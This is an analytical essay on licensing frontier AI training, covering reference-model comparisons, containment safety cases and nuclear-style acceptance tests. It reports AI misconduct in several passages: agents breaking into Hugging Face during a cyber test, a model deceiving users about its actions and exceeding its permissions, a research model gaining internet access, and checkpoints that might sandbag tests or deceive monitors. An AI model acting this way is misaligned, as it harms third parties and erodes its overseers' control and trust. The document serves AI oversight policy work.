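The reviewer also has to look at each dangerous domain. Suppose there are four, with the same gap and the same error in each. If the errors were independent, the chance of exceeding the comparison model in at least one domain would be about 69 per cent, but if they were perfectly correlated, it would stay at 25 per cent. The actual chance is presumably between the two, since one general ability accounts for most but not all of the variation in benchmark scores.

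| Forecast | Chance of exceeding 158 in one domain | In at least one of four, with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 158 | 50% | 94% |
| 156 | 25% | 69% |
| 153 | 5% | 18% |
| 151 | 1% | 4% |

A reviewer who wanted the last column below 5 per cent would need the forecast to be about 7 points below the comparison model, a much larger gap than "similar ability" suggests. A developer could also reduce the error with larger proxy runs, and halving it to 1.5 points would reduce the required gap to about 3.5 points.

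If a model equal to the comparison model adds little risk, a model half a point stronger probably adds little more. But the developer is then claiming that its model is "not much more dangerous" rather than "no more dangerous", and it needs some idea of how quickly danger rises with ability, which the comparison was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What a quiet record proves

The claim that the comparison model has proved tolerable usually rests on the absence of a catastrophe, which is weak evidence when catastrophes are rare. A year without one shows with 95 per cent confidence only that the underlying rate is below about three a year. The imaginary model in the safety case by Buhl and colleagues had to keep that rate below one in ten million a year. To support that figure from the model's record alone, a developer would need about 30 million years of use without a catastrophe.

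An existing model's record is more useful if the developer counts near misses, attempted misuse and small incidents, which happen often enough to measure, though the record may then look worse. After 2026, several developers would have to explain why models from a family that broke into other companies' systems should count as a safe baseline. Under the European rule, a reference model can lose its status, and the developer then has six months to find another or to complete the full assessment for the model that relied on it. Six months is workable for a product on the market, but a training run might finish sooner, so a licence based on a comparison would need a much quicker way to reopen the decision.

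Defenders can answer that, whatever the absolute level of risk, society has accepted it and one more model hardly changes it. This reply is fair, but it makes whether a risk is tolerable a political judgement. A regulator that never formally decided to accept the first model may not want its silence to count as approval.

### When one more model does add risk

The strength of the argument depends heavily on the kind of harm. An attacker who wants to misuse AI needs only one good assistant, so the danger depends mainly on the most helpful model within reach, and a second model of equal ability adds little. It does add some danger, because the attacker can probe another set of safeguards and can split a suspicious project between two companies so that neither sees all of it.

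The risk that some model will escape its developer's control grows with the number of models, even if each new one is no more dangerous than the last. Suppose each model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping over some period. If the models are independent, the chance that at least one of ten escapes is about one in a hundred, and the tenth adds almost exactly as much to it as the first. The total is smaller if the models share a fault, because they would tend to fail together, but the nine existing models still don't prevent the tenth from escaping. A developer would also have little excuse for its own accident just because a competitor was equally likely to have one.

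The comparison can therefore be substantial evidence of safety for cyberattacks or weapons, where a reviewer would ask whether attackers already have an equally capable model, but it is much weaker evidence for loss of control. A single overall verdict of "similarly safe" would hide this difference, so the European rule is right to assess each risk separately.

### The rising baseline

Each approved model can become the comparison for the next, so increases in risk that seem negligible one at a time can add up.

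This can happen even when every forecast is honest. Take the invented index again, and suppose developers always forecast 2 points below the strongest model in use, with unbiased errors of 3 points. One time in four, the new model comes out stronger than the strongest model in use and, if the reviewer lets it into use, sets a new baseline. Otherwise the baseline stays where it was. On average the baseline rises by about 0.45 points per approval, or 4.5 points after ten, although no developer ever forecast an increase. A reviewer can prevent this by testing each finished model and refusing any that exceeds the old baseline, but would then refuse one expensive model in four.

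Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, raise a similar worry about companies' own rules. They scored the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries, and found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. They warn that this could gradually weaken standards across the companies. Each company could still truthfully say that it was no worse than the others. They also recommend that companies explicitly state how much risk they will accept, partly so that outsiders can see when a standard slips.

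One reply is to fix the baseline at a date. OpenAI already does this in part of its framework, where the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives a novice with "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". Models released later do not change this baseline. The disadvantage is that a fixed baseline gradually turns into an absolute threshold. By 2026 a model can far exceed the tools of 2021 while adding nothing to what an attacker can already download, and a developer will argue, with some justification, that blocking it protects nobody.

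The European rule addresses the problem by limiting which models can serve as a reference. Apart from models that predate the chapter, a reference model must have completed the full assessment. A model that skipped part of the assessment by comparison with an earlier model apparently cannot serve as the reference for the next one, though Samwald and colleagues do not say so outright. If that reading is right, every new reference model needs a full assessment of its own. A licensing body should state this requirement explicitly.

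OpenAI's clause assumes that the rival's model is already out and that OpenAI can do nothing about it. A regulator, unlike a single company, can hold the rival to the same rule. This removes much of the reason for comparing a new model with a less safe one, except where the rival is outside the regulator's reach or has already released its weights.

### Open weights and guarded access

Two models with the same abilities can pose very different risks if one runs on its developer's servers and the other has been downloaded to thousands of computers. The company running the first can refuse requests, watch for abuse, ban users and withdraw the model. Users can train an open-weight model to stop refusing, and nobody can recall the copies. Under OpenAI's framework, releasing an existing model's weights can count as a significant change that calls for a new assessment, and the company would include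 fine-tuning when testing what attackers could get the model to do.

The argument about misuse is strongest when the comparison model is open and the planned one will be guarded, because an attacker would have no reason to prefer the guarded one. Samwald and colleagues accept a narrow form of this argument. They exempt a model from their security requirements if it is weaker than at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief would gain nothing. Equal ability proves very little if the comparison model is guarded and the planned one will be open. The same is true if only vetted customers can use the comparison model, since the people the reviewer is worried about have not had access to it.

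Before training, a developer can promise to guard access to its model but cannot yet demonstrate that it will. Anyone who steals the weights could also use or publish them without those safeguards, so the promise depends on the company's security from the first checkpoint onwards. If the baseline is an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it, so one careless release would permanently lower the safety standard for every developer that can claim its model is no worse.

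### A successor that did worse

The comparison seems safest when a developer makes a modest update to its own model, because it knows the predecessor thoroughly. GPT-6.1 Astra was roughly such an update. OpenAI withheld it in September 2026, less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described the model's two faults in a Wall Street Journal interview quoted by thezvi. The first was deception, as the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. The second concerned what OpenAI calls scope authorisation. The model went ahead without permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when doing so might be unsafe.

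A forecast from compute would have missed these faults, because scaling laws and benchmark curves predict what a model can do, and neither fault is a lack of ability. Samwald and colleagues list propensities among what a developer must compare, but before training the developer can only point to the predecessor's behaviour and to methods that have changed little. Both would probably have looked reassuring in this case.

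The developer has several answers. Internal tests found the regression before release, so a comparison made in advance and checked afterwards would have given the right result. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. And a somewhat more deceptive model is no more useful to a terrorist than its predecessor, so the argument about misuse still holds.

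These answers address release well, but they help less with training and internal testing, where a model that exceeds its authority can already do damage. A reviewer asked to approve OpenAI's next round of reinforcement learning on the same base model would know that the last round had gone wrong, and would want to know what the company had changed and what would contain the model if training went wrong again.

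## Arguing that the training run itself will be safe

A developer can argue that a model will be contained during training without predicting much about the model. The developer describes the computers, network, monitoring and people around the run, and argues that these will prevent harm however capable the model becomes. This argument doesn't require showing that the model is incapable of harm. Clymer and colleagues would call it a control argument, here applied only to training.

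Laboratory staff who receive an unidentified pathogen reason in a similar way. They do not know how dangerous the sample is, so they open it in their most secure room and make sure that nothing escapes.

A training run can cause harm outside itself if someone steals the weights, if the model acts on systems it isn't supposed to use, or if employees start working with a half-trained copy. The main danger depends on the stage. In pretraining, the model predicts text from a fixed collection and can't act unless someone takes a checkpoint and gives it tools, so theft matters most. In reinforcement learning, an agent may repeatedly run code and use tools, and it is rewarded for whatever works.

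People who favour this approach start from the premise that nobody can put a ceiling on a model's abilities before training it, and OpenAI's Astra gives them some support. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 7 August 2026) reports that tests over the previous few days had left the company unable to rule out the "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, which was still under development. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI has not published any forecast it made before training Astra, so this does not prove that forecasting failed. But the company was clearly relying on tests of an existing model to find out whether it had reached that level.

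OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires sufficient safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the Critical level, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. A developer that waits for a test result before adding these safeguards may already have trained a Critical model under safeguards designed for a weaker one.

### The holds of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete their task (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*). OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which suggests that its research was less well protected than its products.

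OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let the work resume one workload at a time. In August it announced a two-week pause in RL training of the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs for longer. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a reaction to Hugging Face specifically. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), it had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

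OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes changes to the company's network controls and monitoring. OpenAI designed the network controls so that one breached workload does not by itself give access to the internet. It also extended its monitoring, which had focused on internal use and frontier RL runs and left out some other work with tools. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 per cent to the compute used by the monitored activity.

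A reviewer could check much of this before a run starts, for example by staging a false alarm and timing the response. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its system picking up a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An agent can do a great deal in that hour. The Chinese technology site IT Home reports that a newer "Control Room" system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so most of the delay is in deciding whether to give the order.

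### What OpenAI wants in a training safety case

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a first outline of the structured safety documentation the company says developers should have to produce before continuing any frontier RL run. The evidence covers alignment training (teaching the model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring.

For alignment training, developers should clean up the training tasks and penalise models that get a high score by cheating, according to The Indian Express. They should track how often models recognise a test as a test, and set a rate that would block further progress. Their automated graders should not see a model's written reasoning, because a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide its intentions there. For containment, developers should attack their own sealed environments and every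 service the model could touch, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents did. For monitoring, they need a live system that catches nearly all misaligned actions and pauses the run if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time.

OpenAI also wants someone from another team in the company to argue against the case. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, this person looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissent report that includes an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw might invalidate the case, the company must be ready to pause all the runs that depend on it.

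The dissent report seems the most useful part for an outside regulator, which could read the objections and the developer's replies. The vetoes are less reassuring, because everyone who holds one works for the company that wants to do the training run. OpenAI does say auditors should have enough access to verify the case.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. Before that stage begins, the developer already has a pretrained model it can test, so a reviewer is in a much better position than one who has only a plan. An organization that wanted a safety case before any training would have to write the pretraining part itself, probably focusing mostly on theft and the choice of data. OpenAI treats a full safety case as a goal that this documentation does not yet meet.

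On 18 November, OpenAI explained which safeguards it relies on at each of the stages it distinguishes in its safety reviews. During training, it relies mainly on sealed environments and monitoring because it cannot yet depend on the model's alignment. It now believes that frontier training should have no live internet access, and it says the Hugging Face incident showed why sealing the environment is not enough on its own.

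### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's proposal

Anthropic has held back a model at an earlier stage, by postponing its next pretraining run from November to January. In his essay of 30 November, Amodei said the delay of at least six weeks was for better protection of the weights and better alignment. According to Mathur, Amodei said that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the delay. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and it now assesses whether a major algorithmic advance is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

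Mathur proposes a law that would require developers to assess risks before they train a new model or use one internally. The assessment would cover alignment, monitoring and security, which is almost the same list as OpenAI's. As Mathur describes it, the assessment would not include a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic had also told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, so the announcement was not new. Even this critic accepts that the schedule probably did change, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The complaint is mostly an argument for Amodei's law, because a regulator that had received the original schedule could check the delay. Amodei says that voluntary action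 by individual companies will not be enough.

### Weaker models as test attackers

The safeguards for a training run exist before it starts, so a developer can show a reviewer its network design, its alarm drills and the results of test attacks on its sealed environment. But people and today's models carry out those attacks, and the environment will have to contain a model that may be better at breaking out than any of them.

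A developer can infer that safeguards that held against these attackers will also hold against the planned model only if that model is not much better at escaping than the attackers were. So the developer still needs to forecast the model's ability. OpenAI seems to accept this, since it says it judges at each stage whether its protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities. If the safeguards were sufficient for any model, they would also justify a run a thousand times larger, which few security engineers would approve.

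Adding layers of protection helps less than it appears to, because any error in estimating the strength of each layer multiplies across all of them. Suppose a developer has three independent layers, and its test attackers get through each one once in 100 tries. They would get through all three once in a million tries, so a run with a million attempts would produce about one escape. If the new model gets through each layer once in 10 tries, the same run would produce about 1,000 escapes. Real layers also tend to share weaknesses, which makes escapes more likely. Even the 1-in-100 figure takes hundreds of tests to establish, since after 300 failed attacks on a layer the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the success rate is below about 1 per cent.

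OpenAI's experience in the autumn shows that containment is hard even with current models. In September, after the company had tightened its controls and restarted its large run, a research model gained limited internet access. IT Home dates this to 20 September, while Singh, in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, gives 2 September. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its strongest models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. Later that month two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in its internal system. The model's internet access was brief, and OpenAI responded by stopping the work and starting a campaign to find further weaknesses. But a reviewer who had approved its training in August because of the new controls would have seen them fail within weeks.

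Evidence about alignment also carries over unreliably from one model to the next. OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI withheld Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it acted without permission too often, although the results from the two earlier models suggested it would behave at least as well as Astra.

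New kinds of model can also fail in ways that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for very long tasks that failed during internal use in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured. According to InfoCom, OpenAI also finds that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, although its proposed capability limits would depend first on how well people can monitor a model.

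Still, the developer needs a narrower forecast here than in an inability argument. If the weights are secure and the model cannot reach anyone outside, its knowledge of pathogens does not matter, so the developer needs to bound the skills that would help the model get out, chiefly hacking and deceiving its monitors. Some safeguards also depend much less than others on the model's ability. A better hacker is more likely to find the flaw in a software barrier, but a cluster with no physical connection to the internet stays disconnected however capable the model is. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to the absence of a connection than to a barrier guarding one. The developer would also have to make a case about its staff, because somebody could plug in a cable or carry out a disk.

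### Repeating the tests as the model grows

Defenders of the approach can reply that the testing can be done in stages. OpenAI recommends that, after a safety analysis, developers use checkpoints from the frontier run itself to attack the sealed environment. The attackers then improve along with the model in training, so the forecast only has to extend to the next test.

Pausing training to test could help the invented developer with a 2-hour model and a 17-hour forecast, if task length is a rough guide to skill at escaping. If it tested only before training, its attackers would be about eight times weaker than the finished model. If it also paused to test at 4, 8 and 16 hours, its attackers would never be much less than half as capable as the model in training. An error in the forecast would matter less too, because the developer would see if the model reached 8 hours sooner than forecast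 and could stop there.

This is probably the best answer available, but the tests are themselves risky, because the developer has to let a model attack the environment whose strength is in doubt. A checkpoint may also be a poor attacker. One taken during pretraining has learned only to predict text, so the developer would have to give it some training as an agent before the test could be informative. A later one might be able to deceive its monitors, and could then hold back during the test and hide the weaknesses it found. Comparing its results with those of human experts and earlier models would expose an obvious lack of effort, but would be less useful for a model more capable than all of them.

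Repeated tests also protect people only if someone stops the run after a bad result. OpenAI's 11-day halt suggests that OpenAI will sometimes stop a run at its own expense. A regulator would presumably want its own power to order a halt.

### After the run

A safety case for the training run stops applying when the run ends. According to IT Home, OpenAI's staff can then give the model access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The company leans more on alignment at that stage, though it says it cannot yet fully rely on alignment during training. A containment argument does not support giving the model this access, because the model is no longer contained. A reviewer can require the model to stay in its sealed environment until a second review, but that review will need the evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour that the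 first was meant to do without.

The weights remain worth stealing after the training run ends, so the security part of the safety case also needs to cover the time until the developer deletes every copy, even if it never releases the model.

The developer may also want to use the new model to build the next one. Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company can do this with a significantly more capable model, and Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day one. Tech Trenches objects that the voluntary rule exempts safety, security and alignment work, and that Anthropic decides which projects qualify. An outside evaluator could make that decision, but would need to see much more of the company's research than the training run the reviewer approved.

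## How US nuclear licences fix acceptance tests before construction

A second review after training does not have to reopen every question. If the regulator and the developer settle the acceptance tests before training, the developer will know from the start exactly what would stop it from using the model.

Nuclear power has the most developed version of this idea. Since 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, has issued combined licences that allow a company to build a reactor and then run it. Each licence contains several hundred acceptance tests, and the company cannot load fuel until the NRC finds that the plant has passed them all. The rules are in Part 52 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

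### Why two licences became one

Under the older rules in Part 50, which companies can still use, a reactor needs two licences. The NRC grants a construction permit based on a preliminary design. It grants an operating licence only after reviewing the final design, by which time the plant may be nearly complete. Opponents can ask for a hearing at both stages.

The advantage of the second review is that the NRC can look at an actual plant. But an owner could spend billions of dollars and then wait years for permission to operate it. The best-known case is Shoreham, on Long Island, which cost about $6 billion. Local governments refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant closed in 1989 without entering commercial operation.

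The NRC introduced Part 52 in the same year so that these arguments would happen before construction. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) lists ending unnecessary delays in starting up completed plants as one of Part 52's goals. Belfield has much the same worry about refusing a finished AI model.

### From a certified design to a loaded reactor

A manufacturer first asks the NRC to certify a standard reactor design, as Westinghouse did with its AP1000. A company that wants to build the reactor can rely on that certification when it applies for a combined licence for a particular site, so the review can concentrate on whatever the certification did not settle.

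The NRC then writes the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC) into the licence. Most come from the certified design, and the rest concern the site. By law, they must be necessary and sufficient to give the NRC reasonable assurance, if the company meets them all, that the plant matches its licence and will operate safely. According to the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations, the NRC can find some criteria met when it issues the licence, and those drop off the list.

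The company carries out the tests during construction and sends the NRC a closure notice for each completed item. NRC staff review every notice, inspect a sample of the work, and announce their provisional decisions in the Federal Register. In a notice about a reactor in Georgia, the NRC (2017) explained that closure would not be final until it had found, at the end of construction, that the plant met every criterion. Lawyers call this the 52.103(g) finding, after the paragraph that requires it. Without it, the company may not load fuel or otherwise operate the plant.

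eCFR's *Operation under a combined license* gives the public one more chance to object, on narrow grounds. The NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the planned fuel loading, and anyone whose interests the plant may affect has 60 days to request a hearing. They must make an initial case that the plant does not or will not meet a particular acceptance criterion, and that the specific consequences would undermine adequate protection of the public. The NRC can let the plant run before a hearing is finished if it judges that safe enough.

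An objector who thinks the criterion itself was badly chosen cannot argue that in this hearing. They can petition the NRC to change the terms of the licence, but the petition delays fuel loading only if the NRC grants it and makes its order effective immediately. After the finding, the ITAAC generally expire, and the plant comes under the NRC's ordinary oversight of operating reactors.

### One entry in the list

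Entry 802 in the licence for Vogtle Unit 3, an AP1000 in Georgia, concerns electrical cables. A reactor has several independent sets of safety equipment, and the builder has to keep their cables apart so that one fire, for example, cannot disable them all. "Class 1E" is the industry's label for safety-related electrical equipment, a "division" is one of the independent sets, and a "raceway" is a tray or conduit that carries cables. The entry has three columns, which Southern Nuclear's *ITAAC Closure Notification* (2022) reproduces in full:

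| Design commitment | Inspections, tests, analyses | Acceptance criteria |
|---|---|---|
| "Physical separation is maintained between Class 1E divisions", and between those divisions and other cables | "Inspections of the as-built raceways that route Class 1E cables" to confirm the listed distances | In the simplest case, at least 5 feet of vertical and 3 feet of horizontal separation |

The first column contains a commitment about the design, the second gives the method of checking it, and the third gives the result that counts as success. The third column also lists six other arrangements with smaller distances, down to one inch where both raceways are enclosed. Because the criteria are measurable distances, two inspectors checking the same raceways should reach the same verdict.

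Southern Nuclear, which holds the licence on behalf of the plant's owners, closed the entry with a five-page enclosure explaining how it had inspected the raceways and where the NRC could find the records. The entry covers only part of one building, and other entries cover cables elsewhere.

### What happened at Vogtle

Two reactors have been through the whole process, Units 3 and 4 at Vogtle.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
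|---|---|---|
| Combined licence | 10 February 2012 | 10 February 2012 |
| Original date for operation | 2016 | 2017 |
| Number of ITAAC at completion | 398 | 364 |
| All ITAAC complete | 29 July 2022 | 20 July 2023 |
| 52.103(g) finding | 3 August 2022 | 28 July 2023 |
| Commercial operation | 31 July 2023 | 29 April 2024 |

The ITAAC counts come from two company announcements, Georgia Power's *All ITAACs have been submitted for Vogtle Unit 3* (2022) and its counterpart for Unit 4. The counts are much lower than 802 would suggest because Southern Nuclear found the paperwork excessive and had the NRC merge many entries and delete duplicates.

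The last step was fast because the NRC had been checking the closure notices throughout construction. The finding took five days for Unit 3 and eight for Unit 4. Construction itself was slow, and the project's estimated cost rose from $14 billion when it won state approval in 2009 to nearly $28 billion by 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC concluded that its own work had caused no unnecessary delay, and the dates support this self-assessment for at least the last step.

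The cable problem at Vogtle shows what the tests could and could not do. In late 2020 Southern Nuclear's staff wrote 57 reports about cables that were too close together. The company stopped work in March 2021 to investigate, and the NRC sent a special inspection team that summer. The NRC's *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 3 and 4* (2021) describes 26 cases in which quality-control staff reviewed a finished installation and missed the faults. After its own investigation, the company blamed a culture in which people did not follow or enforce standards. WABE's *Nuclear Regulators Up Scrutiny Of Plant Vogtle, Citing Issues* cites about 600 reported failures to meet the separation requirements. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC heightens oversight at Vogtle-3 project* reports that the NRC made its findings final in November and increased its oversight.

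The company found these faults by walking through the plant, and the special inspection left the ITAAC to other inspectors. The ITAAC mattered because they supported the NRC's judgement that the faults posed no immediate danger. The reactor held no fuel, and Southern Nuclear would have to fix the faults before the NRC could allow any to be loaded. Cable faults still kept appearing. The NRC recorded another failure on 21 June 2022, six weeks before Unit 3's finding, and its inspectors reported an ITAAC violation at Unit 4 in the quarter before that unit's finding. The inspectors rated both as having very low safety significance.

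The NRC licensed two more AP1000s, at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, in March 2012. The owners stopped work in July 2017, a few months after Westinghouse went bankrupt, and the NRC ended the licences in 2019, so it is unknown whether those units would have passed their acceptance tests. Only two reactors have therefore been through the full process, both of the same design and built by one company on one site.

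### Disputes over wording

The ITAAC are legal requirements, so the company has to meet them exactly as written. The NRC's lessons-learned report gives many examples of the trouble this caused, and most have an obvious counterpart in tests of AI models.

One criterion required a protective coating to have a density of at least 100 pounds per cubic foot. A batch measured 99.88, and the company had to write an analysis to justify using it. Another test specified nitrogen when compressed air would have worked equally well, and the company needed a licence amendment to make the switch. An AI test that names specific software for running the model would cause the same problem once better software came out.

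Some disputes were about what a test was for. Southern Nuclear thought the entry on access control required it only to confirm that barriers were in place. The NRC had meant the company to show that the barriers worked, and the company eventually did the extra tests. Other entries called for "pre-operational" pressure and temperature without giving figures. For one set of valves, a test at full operating conditions would have caused a violent loss of pressure in the plant.

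One entry was impossible to satisfy. It required an inspection of the sheaths around certain temperature sensors after installation, but workers could install the sensors only once fuel was in the reactor, and the company could not load fuel until it had passed the inspection. The NRC fixed this by removing the words "as-built". That circularity came from a drafting mistake, but AI developers would face a real one.

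### Designs with parts left blank

A combined licence works best when the design is complete, but in the 1990s manufacturers told the NRC that they could not complete some parts of it. Any digital control system they specified would be out of date before anyone built the plant, and the final piping analysis depended on components that nobody had bought yet.

The NRC let manufacturers use design acceptance criteria instead. A manufacturer described the procedure for completing that part of the design and the limits the result had to meet, and the NRC certified the rest. The criteria became a special kind of ITAAC, so a company could finish the design after it got its licence, and the NRC would check the work then.

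Critics objected that the NRC was approving designs it had not seen. Questions that opponents could have contested at the licensing hearing became inspection items after it had closed. It is also easier to confirm that engineers followed an agreed procedure than that they produced a safe control system. But the alternative was to license reactors with obsolete electronics, or to wait.

The plan for a training run is largely blank in the same way. A developer often chooses reinforcement-learning tasks during the run, based on how the model is doing. A reviewer could approve only a procedure for choosing them, such as having staff check each task for ways to cheat. The objection that critics raised about the control room would then apply to most of the training run.

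### Changes since 2025

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations, but the 52.103(g) requirement was still in force in July 2026. According to the eCFR, the same requirement appears in Part 53, a newer set of rules that covers many kinds of reactor.

The NRC does not want to use ITAAC for every reactor, though. In May 2026 it proposed a separate Part 57 for microreactors, very small reactors that companies hope to build in large numbers. Its *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) rejects the combined licence for these reactors because the ITAAC requirements were designed for conventional water-cooled reactors and because the hearing at the end could cause delays. A company could instead submit its final design at the start and apply for both older-style licences together. The president's order set a deadline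 of 23 November 2026 for the final rule.

A second proposal, in July 2026, would amend Part 52 itself. It would let companies change a certified design more easily during construction, after complaints that some of the amendments at Vogtle had little to do with safety. According to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, it would also let applicants propose alternatives to fixed numerical criteria, many of which reflect what engineers knew when the NRC wrote them. The magazine reports that the NRC aimed to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

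An AI regulator should probably take the microreactor decision seriously, because the NRC has decades of experience with reactors and still doubts that this method suits unfamiliar types of reactor.

### Three sample tests for a planned model

The invented tests below use the NRC's three columns to show what a reviewer might attach to an approval. The second uses the 40-hour threshold from the earlier example of a developer forecasting its model's cyber ability.

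| Commitment | Test | Acceptance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the training cluster can reach an outside network | Before training, and again before reinforcement learning, outside testers spend four weeks trying to send data out, using people and the developer's strongest existing model. They also stage 20 alarms at random times | No data gets out, and staff pause the work within 30 minutes in all 20 alarms |
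| The model cannot carry out cyberattacks that would take a skilled person 40 hours | After each stage of training, an independent evaluator sets 100 unpublished tasks of that length, with ten attempts at each, good tools and a fixed budget for fine-tuning | The model completes no more than 4 of the 100 tasks |
| The model stays within the permissions its users give it | Before employees use the model, an evaluator gives it 1,000 long tasks in a sealed copy of the company's systems, where breaking a rule is the quickest way to finish | The model breaks no rules, and shows signs of recognising the test in no more than 10 tasks |

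The cluster test is the most like an ITAAC because it examines a physical installation that exists before the run, and the developer can repair any fault that testers find. Even so, if staff respond in time in all twenty trials, that result shows with 95 per cent confidence only that they respond in time on at least 86 per cent of occasions.

For the cyber test, the reviewer first has to decide what "cannot" means. If it means completing fewer than one task in ten, the test could set 100 tasks and allow up to four successes. A dangerous model that succeeds on 10 per cent of tasks would then pass only 2.4 per cent of the time, and a weaker model that succeeds on 2 per cent would pass about 95 per cent of the time. A test with 30 tasks and no successes allowed would be cheaper and almost as good at catching the dangerous model, which would pass 4 per cent of the time. But it would fail the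 weaker model almost half the time, and a developer with a billion-dollar run at stake would reasonably object.

The larger test is a lot of work to prepare, because someone has to confirm that each task takes a skilled person about 40 hours. That means 4,000 hours if one person tries each task once. The evaluator must also keep the tasks secret, because a developer could train its model on them. The NRC can publish every ITAAC without weakening any of them, because a builder who knows the required distance between cables still has to place them that far apart.

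The permissions test allows no violations, but finding none in 1,000 tasks is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a model that passed could still break the rules about 30 times a day if employees gave it 10,000 similar tasks daily.

The NRC learned at Vogtle that acceptance tests need to be clear, and all three of these tests would need the same clarity. The reviewer would have to define "good tools" and "breaks no rules" before the run, and let evaluators update the tools without new approval.

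### What a reactor's tests assume

The inspection in entry 802 only confirms that the builder provided the five feet of separation specified in the drawings. Engineers had already settled that this distance is safe, using what they know about electrical faults and fire, and the NRC had accepted their reasoning when it approved the design. Most ITAAC work this way. Together they show that the plant matches the design the NRC approved, and the case for the plant's safety comes mainly from that design.

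A planned model has no equivalent of a reactor's design drawings, so acceptance tests would have to provide most of the evidence for safety. Those tests can reveal only the abilities they look for. A reviewer could honestly call a list of tests for a planned model the best available, but not "sufficient" in the sense that Part 52 requires, which makes it a weaker basis for a promise made before training.

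This makes the narrow hearing at the end of Part 52 a poor template for AI licensing. The most likely objection to a finished AI model is that it has a dangerous ability nobody thought to test. Under a rule like the NRC's, an objector would have to show that the model fails one of the agreed tests, but it might pass them all. An AI licence would need a way for new evidence to reopen the criteria. But the more easily a regulator can add tests later, the less certainty the developer gets from agreeing them in advance, and that certainty was the scheme's main attraction.

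The other large difference is when the danger begins. A reactor without fuel poses no radiation hazard, so the NRC can run every important test before anything serious can go wrong. A model has to be trained before anyone can test it, and the training can itself be dangerous. The temperature sensors raised the same problem, but here a regulator cannot solve it by deleting a phrase.

A regulator could reduce the problem by dividing the run into stages and requiring a test before each increase in danger, such as the first use of tools, the first internal users and release. Nuclear operators also proceed in stages after loading fuel. Vogtle Unit 3 spent almost a year on startup and testing before it entered commercial operation. But the first AI stage would still produce weights worth stealing, so the cluster would have to pass its security test before pretraining.

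A failed test would also be harder to fix reliably in an AI model. At Vogtle, workers could move the cables. A developer whose model completes 30 of the 100 cyber tasks can train it to refuse or put safeguards around it, but the ability is likely to remain in the weights. The regulator would then have to choose between refusing a finished model that cost billions and relaxing a criterion it had agreed to. Part 52 offers little guidance on that choice, because the NRC has reached the final decision only twice and approved the plant both times.

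## Making the declared training plan a condition of the licence

In addition to acceptance tests on the finished model, a regulator can require the developer to follow its declared training plan or ask for approval again. The arguments for approval all depend on that plan. A forecast that a model will manage 17-hour tasks is based on a certain amount of compute and certain methods, and engineers design a sealed environment with particular tools in mind. If the developer changes any of these during the run, it may produce a model that nobody has reviewed.

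But requiring a developer to seek approval for every change would make training impractical, so the regulator has to decide which changes are material. US nuclear regulators have revised their criteria for this more than once, and US medical regulators now approve some planned changes in advance.

### What a plan could fix

| Part of the plan | Can a reviewer check it? | Does it bear on danger? |
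|---|---|---|
| Pretraining compute | Yes, from chip records and electricity use | Yes, it is the main input to a forecast of ability |
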